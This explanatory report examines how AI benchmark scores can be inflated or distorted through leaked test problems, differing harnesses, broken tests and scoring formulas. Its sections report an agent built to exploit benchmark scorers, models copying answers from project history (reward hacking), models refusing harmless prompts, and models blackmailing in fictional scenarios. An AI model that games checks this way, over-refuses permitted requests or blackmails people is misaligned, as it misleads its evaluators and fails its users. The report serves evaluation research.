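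They also proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since ordinary software found the exact answer for both leaderboards. Under mean win rate, the order of two models can also change when a third joins the leaderboard, so a developer might shift the ranking by entering more models. HELM dropped mean win rate from one of its leaderboards in 2025, partly because a model's score depends on which other models are included.

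The study shows that manipulation is possible under assumptions that favour the manipulator. In practice, training on leaked questions rarely produces a perfect score, and it can make the model worse at other tasks. The study also doesn't estimate how often developers train on leaked questions, which would be hard to do for closed models because their training data are secret.

### Testing for a leak with held-out problems

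An evaluator can look for a leak without seeing the training data by comparing the model's scores on questions the developer could read and questions it could not. Epoch has published such comparisons for several OpenAI models.

By 2026 FrontierMath had 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 harder ones in an expansion called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 statements and 237 of the solutions in Tiers 1–3, and the statements and solutions of 28 problems in Tier 4. Epoch kept the other 20 Tier 4 problems to itself. Withholding whole problems is a stronger safeguard than withholding only solutions, because a developer that knows a question can pay a mathematician to solve it.

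The results for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solution | Solved, where Epoch held it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
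| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received, the opposite of what a leak would cause. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI found neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant.

These comparisons could have revealed a large leak but not a small one. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, chance can easily produce a difference of up to 15 points. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier, which would hide any advantage from access. Epoch could help settle this by running a rival's model on the same two groups of problems. The rival never had the solutions, so the difference between its two scores would measure how much the groups differ in difficulty. Epoch could then subtract that from the difference between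 OpenAI's scores.

Held-out questions also do not stay completely secret once testing starts, because Epoch has to send them through the developer's computers to test a closed model. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because of technical problems with its usual method. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether a company would search its records for test questions. One thought it somewhat unlikely, given the privacy rules and the risk that an employee would report it. Benchmarks with hidden safety prompts have the same weakness, which double-blind testing is meant to remove.

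### The corrected problems and GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of the problems are public. Epoch AI states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but in describing the new version it does not say how many problems that part contains.

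In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement, OpenAI reported that the new model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83%. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so Astra's score means 40 correct answers and Fable 5.1's means 36. OpenAI tested its own models and reported the best score at any level of effort. It did not report separate results for held-out problems.

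Even so, access alone is very unlikely to explain a score this high. Epoch removed seven problems from Tier 4, so if it is still holding out the same problems as before, at least 13 of the original 20 held-out problems remain in the test. In that case, Astra solved at least 12 of those 13, because it missed only one problem on the whole test. Its four-problem lead over Fable 5.1 is less secure, because a few leaked solutions or a more generous harness could explain it.

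OpenAI also changed its rival's score after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the announcement. Fable 5.1's score was 87.8% (36 problems) in the first copy, 78% (32) about three hours later, and 83% (34) by the next day. OpenAI has since restored the original score. Astra's score stayed the same throughout, so for some hours its lead looked twice as large as it does now.

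An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the company had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Some of the other changes favoured Anthropic, whose models scored higher on a health benchmark as a result. The changes are documented, but they don't establish that OpenAI intended to make a rival look worse. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late revisions but wanted developers to report what had changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

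### Problems without a known answer

Epoch has since built tests from problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer for a developer to buy or leak. For its Open Problems collection, working mathematicians propose questions that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board selects the notable ones. A computer program must be able to check any solution, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in the collection.

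Epoch also changed the terms of access. It charges for the checking programs and promises, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, to offer them to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive deals. This removes the privilege OpenAI had with the original benchmark, but developers that pay can still test far more candidate solutions than those that don't.

FrontierMath Erdős applies the same idea to open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two of them, or 3%, and other models solved practically none, according to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, an account of Epoch's results by the software vendor MindStudio. One more solution would raise Astra's score by half.

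A problem that everyone believes is open may still have a forgotten solution. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This broke no rule, because FrontierMath allows web searches. Unsolved problems are also hard to replace, and each solution leaves one fewer for the next test. Epoch uses the fees for its checking programs to help pay for new ones.

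## Test conditions and disputed tests: ARC-AGI-3 and SWE-bench

A developer can change a model's score without seeing any test questions by changing the harness, the software around the model. In September 2026 the foundation ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. It had run the model on the same set of games in two harnesses, and the model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

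ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan a solution. People can solve all the games. The score depends partly on efficiency, which ARC Prize measures by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number a typical human tester needed.

### Two harnesses for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model must decide what to record in notes for later moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

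| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline figure is Astra's best result in that harness, so the two come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Effort hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored 96.7% even with the setting at "none". The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

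OpenAI had objected to the standard conditions in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, had done badly. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

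OpenAI argues that customers get these settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. For someone who plans to use Astra there, the Provider Adapter result is probably the better guide. ARC Prize wants to compare developers under the same conditions, and it believes a future general intelligence should cope with the minimal interface. But the same interface can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and if a model was trained another way, its score might drop less without that access.

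Readers can therefore compare the 62.7% with other models' scores in the Standard harness, such as Sol's earlier 7.8%. The 99.9% is evidence of what Astra and OpenAI's memory features achieve together. ARC Prize does not take either figure as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### OpenAI's launch table

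OpenAI's launch table for Astra listed the model's 99.9% in the same row as 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol. The company disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness with two settings changed, but not that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, and that the site's own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat.

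Even in the Standard harness, Astra scored far higher than Sol, 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI could have printed those two figures, since ARC Prize published the 62.7% on the day of the launch. OpenAI also knew from its July experiment that the two settings had nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, so it had good reason to expect that the table would exaggerate the difference between the models.

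The comparison with Opus 5 has the same weakness. According to The Next Web, Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. This does not guarantee a full score, because the score also depends on the number of actions. Still, the result suggests that much of the 70-point gap in OpenAI's table came from the harness.

Conditions differed in other rows as well, as OpenAI's footnotes show:

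| Benchmark | Difference in conditions | Astra | Best Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | Astra received an extra instruction asking for clean code that a project could accept | 53.3% | 53.5% |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | OpenAI lifted the six-hour limit for its own models; Anthropic's score comes from a version with fewer safeguards | 42.4% | 30.4% |
| BenchCAD (technical design) | Anthropic's scores include three changes to the test | 95.9% | 84.3% |

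Not all of these differences helped OpenAI. Astra still finished just behind on FrontierCode, and OpenAI considers the time limit unimportant because its models work quickly. OpenAI also published results from tests it clearly lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where it scored 57.2% against 65% for Claude Fable 5.1. For a safety test of computer use, it gave its own and Anthropic's models the same generic harness "for a fair comparison", but it did not do the same for ARC-AGI-3.

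ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of result. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels each result with the harness used, so readers can see which scores are comparable. A developer can still copy a mixture of scores from different harnesses into its own announcement.

### How far the harness and the host move a score

Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, has measured these effects on other benchmarks. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* with values that The Decoder read from Epoch's chart for its article *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and SWE-bench Verified is a coding test.

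| What Epoch AI changed | Model and benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt and randomness of the answers | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond | Between 74% and 80% |
| Harness | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond | From about 80% to below 40% |

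The six-point range in the first row may be due to chance, since a single score on 198 questions has a standard error of about three points. The harness matters more on coding tests because it determines which tools the model can use and how the model works through a long task.

The host had the largest effect. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and some of the hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests when they were busy. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. It does not do this for the scores it normally publishes, so the drop below 40% is an extreme case. The errors were technical faults, and nothing suggests that anyone caused them on purpose. But a developer that tests a rival's open-weight model through an unreliable host can publish a misleadingly low score without altering any answers.

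Scores can also depend on the interface used to run the model. Epoch cites the Chinese company MiniMax, which reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, through MiniMax's own interface than through the common standard one. An evaluator that treats every model identically may therefore underestimate some of them. Epoch recommends a standard harness for comparing models and the developers' own products for measuring how much current systems can do. It also warns that if the harness is adapted to each model, developers have an incentive to tune it until the score goes up.

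### High scores without solving the tasks

Harnesses can also contain flaws that let a model score points without doing the work. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated this by building an agent to attack the scoring of eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistance, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

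*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit by the same researchers. They used an AI coding agent to search ten benchmarks for weaknesses and write a working attack on each. An attack had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. The attacks achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, and the audit found 219 separate flaws.

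The most damaging flaws came from not separating the agent from the scoring. On several benchmarks, the agent worked in the same environment as the scoring software, or the scoring relied on results that the agent's code could alter. One such flaw can let an agent cheat on every task. Other benchmarks left the correct answers where the agent could find them.

The Berkeley researchers set out to exploit the benchmarks and found ways to do it, but they did not show that any developer had done the same. A developer that did would have to hide the exploit from anyone who read its test records. A model can also find an exploit without help, which is called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues give the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer advertised a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history left in the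 test environment. If it would otherwise have failed all of those tasks, its score should have been about 61%. The Decoder attributes the copying to a faulty set-up, and there is no evidence that the developer planned it.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. One round of fixes stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but new attacks still worked on most benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. On four benchmarks with a sounder design, repeated rounds cut the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of those four, the researchers' own tool found no remaining attacks, though a different attacker might still succeed. The researchers recommend that benchmark designers separate the agent from the scorer from the start and answer a checklist of 30 questions before release.

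### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

A developer can also influence a comparison by arguing that a test no longer counts. OpenAI has made this argument about two versions of SWE-bench, one of which it released itself.

SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project and asks it to fix the code. The fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests, which the model cannot see. Many of the original problems from 2023 were unclear or had faulty tests, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and released 500 of them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became a standard part of model launches.

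On 23 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features the model had no reason to build. OpenAI also found signs of contamination in its own, Anthropic's and Google's models.

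The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, and it had picked problems that its model often failed. The audit found errors in 82 problems, so at least 16.4% of the full 500 have errors, but it did not cover the other 362. Epoch AI had previously put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

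Because the audit chose problems that models had failed, it could also find tests that reject good solutions, but was unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides evidence on the second kind of error. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, asked four maintainers of the software projects to review fixes for 95 of the problems. The maintainers would have rejected many of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. However, they may reject working code for its style, so their standard is stricter than whether the code is correct.

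OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, calling it imperfect but less contaminated. A LessWrong post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, objected the next day. In July 2026 OpenAI retracted the recommendation after auditing Pro's 731 public tasks, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, and this second review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

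A model can pass a broken task. The best model on Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so this model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete work. On tasks with an unstated requirement, a model may have guessed correctly or remembered the original solution. The flaws could therefore raise or lower a score, and they may not have affected every developer equally.

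### Whether outsiders confirmed the flaws

The evidence on Pro from outside OpenAI is fairly strong. In May 2026, two months before the retraction, the start-up Datacurve picked 30 Pro tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. An AI model judged which solutions were correct, without human reviewers. Datacurve also had a reason to find fault with Pro, because it was promoting a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 70%, but it published its data so that others could check.

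An audit of the full set, described on the same LessWrong page as the February objection, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. The three audits used different methods and definitions of a flaw, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. But all three found tests that required details missing from the task description.

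Artificial Analysis had also dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI's retraction. Some models had been copying the correct solution from the project history. Datacurve had observed this in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed from two Claude models and in none from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Evaluators can prevent this by deleting the later project history, as Epoch AI does before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

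### Who gained when the tests changed

When OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified in February, an Anthropic model was slightly ahead. *State of Benchmarks*, a post on a personal blog, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. That gap of 0.9 points is four or five problems out of 500, and it is far smaller than the 11 points that a change of harness could add to GPT-5's score. OpenAI lost little by being second, but it stopped reporting a test on which it could no longer claim the lead.

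It is less clear who led Pro in February or July. By June, however, Pro was lowering OpenAI's score on the Artificial Analysis index. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, its combined score rose from 65 to 76. It overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73, while Claude Fable 5 took first place with 77.

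The size of the rise comes from how the index is calculated. According to Artificial Analysis' methodology page, *Coding Agent Indexの方法論*, the current version averages three tests with equal weight. If the June version did too, replacing a score of 31 with one of about 64 would add 11 points, although the model had not improved. The choice of test can therefore change a developer's rank as much as a new model might, though in this case an outside firm made the choice and had a good reason for it.

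OpenAI had an interest in both of its decisions, and the way it ran the February audit could have favoured it, because it chose the problems based on o3's failures. Removing only the flawed problems from that set and recalculating the scores would have erased many of its own model's failures but few of its successes. A rival that had passed some of those problems would have gained less. But OpenAI did not publish such a corrected ranking, and its findings embarrassed the company as well as its competitors. It reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and it showed the model reproducing an original fix. In July it retracted its own advice and named no replacement, which suggests it was not trying to steer the industry towards a favourable test.

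The flaws in both benchmarks appear to be real, and the case is stronger for Pro because outsiders found its flaws first. OpenAI's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its audits, but not evidence that it withdrew its support to hide a poor result.

### Audit trails for leaderboards

Outsiders still cannot check whether the models would rank differently if only the sound tasks counted. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone who had the models' task-by-task results could recalculate the ranking.

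He proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the organisers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark was cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a separate score for it.

Such a record would make it harder to dismiss a test merely because a rival leads it, since others could inspect the faults. But a list of unstated requirements would also tell developers what the hidden tests check, so organisers would have to limit the list to tasks they were ready to retire or publish only a summary.

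Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, which are harder to challenge than SWE-bench. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on a coding test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for its previous model. It gave no results for other developers' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them.

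## Safety benchmarks: R-Judge and AILuminate

Safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, resists manipulation or recognises hazards. A developer can raise a model's score on many of them without making the model safer. It can train the model to refuse or condemn nearly everything, including harmless material, or train it on the published test prompts. It can also run the test with filters that its customers will not have. On some benchmarks, a more knowledgeable model scores higher even if it behaves no more safely.

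### How answering "unsafe" every time beats real models

R-Judge consists of 571 records of AI agents at work. The model being tested reads each record and decides whether the agent did something unsafe. The correct answer is "unsafe" for 301 records (52.7%) and "safe" for the other 270. In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues audited R-Judge and three other agent benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They are independent researchers with no connection to the Berkeley audit of coding and agent benchmarks.

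R-Judge ranks models by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the records a model calls unsafe that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of the unsafe records that it catches. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.527, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2(0.527)/1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results had lower F1 scores, between 0.30 and 0.57.

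F1 gives no direct credit for recognising that a record is harmless. Balanced accuracy does, because it averages the share of unsafe records caught and the share of harmless records cleared. The program that always answers "unsafe" therefore scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

The table compares this program with four of the models. The audit reports the share of harmless records cleared and the balanced accuracy. The approximate figures are calculated from those two.

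| | Unsafe records caught | Harmless records cleared | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | about 100% | 4% | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | about 55% | 97% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (OpenAI) | about 39% | 79% | about 0.5 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 84% | 86% | about 0.85 | 0.85 |

Llama-3.1-8B labelled almost everything unsafe and still matched o3-mini's F1 score. Statisticians have known for years that F1 can reward this behaviour. Nothing suggests that Meta trained the model to do this, and the audit contains no claim that any developer exploited the formula. But a developer could get a respectable R-Judge score with a model that hardly distinguishes safe from unsafe behaviour.

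Excessive caution also makes a model less useful to users. The audit included XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions worded like dangerous ones. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of these and o3-mini 30%, while no other model refused more than 15%. Reporting this refusal rate beside a safety benchmark's main score makes blanket refusal easy to spot.

### When general ability counts as safety

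The argument that safety scores may simply reflect general ability goes back to Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) in *Safetywashing*, a word they use for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the safety score across 26 chat models. A correlation of 1 means both scores put the models in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite order.

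| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that voters prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round the model's refusals | −0.31 |
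| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with ability, so a developer could score better on them just by training a larger model. On others, more capable models did worse.

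The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.20, because it leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards correct answers. A developer with a more accurate model could therefore report a better Brier score as improved calibration, even if the model's stated confidence was no more reliable.

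Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one such result. The bias benchmark BBQ contains questions with too little information to answer and, for comparison, questions that state the answer. Google DeepMind presented performance on the questions that state the answer as a safety metric, although it mostly reflects reading comprehension and had a correlation of 0.77 with ability. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake. They also claim that companies do such things for public relations, but offer no evidence of any particular company's motive.

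A safety score that correlates highly with ability can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, whatever the cause. The score becomes misleading when a developer presents it as the result of safety work, or as evidence that the model is safer overall. The same larger model may also know more about weapons, as the WMDP result shows. Ren and colleagues want the correlation with ability reported for every new safety benchmark, and they warn that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good.

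The 2026 audit also found that the results depended on the metric. Across 20 models, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.76 with R-Judge's F1 and 0.71 with its balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records cleared. More knowledgeable models were better at catching unsafe behaviour but hardly any better at recognising harmless behaviour.

Outside R-Judge, the relation varied. More able models were somewhat more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between ability and safe behaviour across 21 models. Across 40 models the correlation was only −0.16, though the difference may be due to chance. Small samples can mislead badly here. On R-Judge, the correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, and it fell to 0.16 after they tested more. Ren and colleagues' figures come from a similarly limited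 set of models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

A model can also score as safe because it lacks ability. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the audit, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, although it was one of the weakest on science questions. The published score doesn't separate its refusals from its failures. AgentHarm does measure more than incompetence, because its scores still correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for ability.

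These disagreements let developers disclose only the results that favor them. GPT-4.1-nano ranked first of the 18 models at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, but 13th on AgentHarm. A developer could publish either result as "agent safety". Wang, Han and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a safety score state what it measures, how it is calculated and which models it covers.

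### AILuminate and its grades

AILuminate is intended as an industry standard with protections against this kind of gaming. MLCommons, a non-profit that also runs widely used tests of computing speed, launched it in December 2024 with support from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of Google, one of the project's chairs, said the benchmark covers "near-term, practical, business value oriented" product safety.

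Some of the companies whose products were graded also helped to write the test. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that was open to anyone and made design decisions by consensus. The paper lists academics and employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and Cohere as authors. It lists none from OpenAI or Anthropic, though it thanks an OpenAI employee for feedback. MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first round of grading because of public interest in them, and gave priority to Mistral for the French version. Sponsors could choose to be included. Google and Meta therefore had a say in the rules of a test that graded their rivals, although there is no evidence that participation helped any company's grade.

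The first round covered 13 systems, according to MLCommons. Each system answers 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and hate. Some prompts imitate users who openly ask for something dangerous, and others imitate users who add a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI models judges whether each answer violates the standard, and people check a small sample.

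The grade depends on S, the percentage of violating answers, and on how S compares with the result of a reference system:

S* = S of the tested system / S of the reference system

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their results as the reference. The last column below assumes the reference system gives 240 violating answers, or 2%.

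| Grade | Condition | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 13 to 120 |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 720 or more |

Only the top grade has a fixed standard. The other grades compare a system with a reference system based on small open models, so if those models improve, a system can drop from Very Good to Good without changing. The grades are also uncertain because the AI judges often mark acceptable answers as violations. The judges make the same errors on the reference system, which reduces the problem, but a system's margin of error can still span more than one grade.

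Like R-Judge's F1, this formula rewards blanket refusal. A system that refused all 12,000 prompts would commit no violations and, barring errors by the judges, would be rated Excellent. MLCommons's rules forbid developers from tuning their systems to selectively refuse questions on the listed hazards, and MLCommons may exclude systems that use any technique likely to raise the score without a matching gain in safety.

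A developer that advertises a grade must sell the system with the same weights, system prompt and safety features that MLCommons tested. This would rule out a substitution like the one Meta made with Llama 4 Maverick on Arena. The developer must also name the benchmark version and mark results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing scores from the practice tests and comparing grades from different versions or languages. Even accidental violations can be penalized, with penalties ranging from a public correction to a permanent ban. MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to check compliance, so some violations could go unnoticed.

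MLCommons lists the main safety benchmark as version 1.0, with public results in English and French. A draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, measures how much a system's safety declines under attack. It covers only unnamed open-weight models, so it cannot yet rank companies. The jailbreak benchmark is needed because AILuminate's fixed prompts do not imitate a skilled attacker. In an early study for the project, the firm PRISM Eval raised an attack's success rate from 8% to 78% with fewer than five revisions.

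### Practice prompts and hidden prompts

AILuminate has a further 12,000 practice prompts, which developers can use to find problems before the official test. MLCommons has published 1,200 of them and provides the full set on request. It drew the practice and hidden sets at random from the same pool, so a system that has not trained on the practice prompts should do about equally well on both.

Sets this large could reveal even modest overfitting, which here means doing better on familiar prompts than on new ones. If a system violates the standard on 2% of prompts, the rate measured on each set has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. A rise from 2.0% on the practice set to 2.4% on the hidden set would be unlikely to be due to chance, provided the prompts are independent.

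No such comparison appears to be public. Ghosh and colleagues left all grades out of their paper because MLCommons may update them. Developers know their own practice results but aren't allowed to publish them. This rule stops a company from advertising an easy practice score, but also keeps outsiders from checking for overfitting. MLCommons could solve this by publishing the difference itself. It says it adds new prompts from time to time and compares results on old and new ones, so it should have the necessary data.

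A developer could train on the practice prompts and still show no gap between the two scores. MLCommons allowed its three suppliers to write some prompts as variations on a common original, and a random draw can put one variation in each set. Training on the practice prompts could then raise both scores, giving the developer an advantage on AILuminate that would disappear with prompts from a new supplier.

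The paper's register of protections shows other gaps. MLCommons keeps the hidden prompts and the AI judges confidential. A developer that had the judges could build them into its product and block every answer they would reject. But the online practice test uses the same private judges, so a developer that ran it often enough could learn what they accept. The register also lists a licence that forbids training on sample prompts, yet the 1,200 public ones carry a Creative Commons licence that allows almost any use with attribution. MLCommons has not required developers to sign an agreement against such training, and it does not search the internet for leaked test prompts.

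MLCommons also sends its hidden prompts to a developer's servers whenever it tests a closed model over the internet. Epoch AI faces the same weakness with FrontierMath. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with MLCommons and others to test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment.

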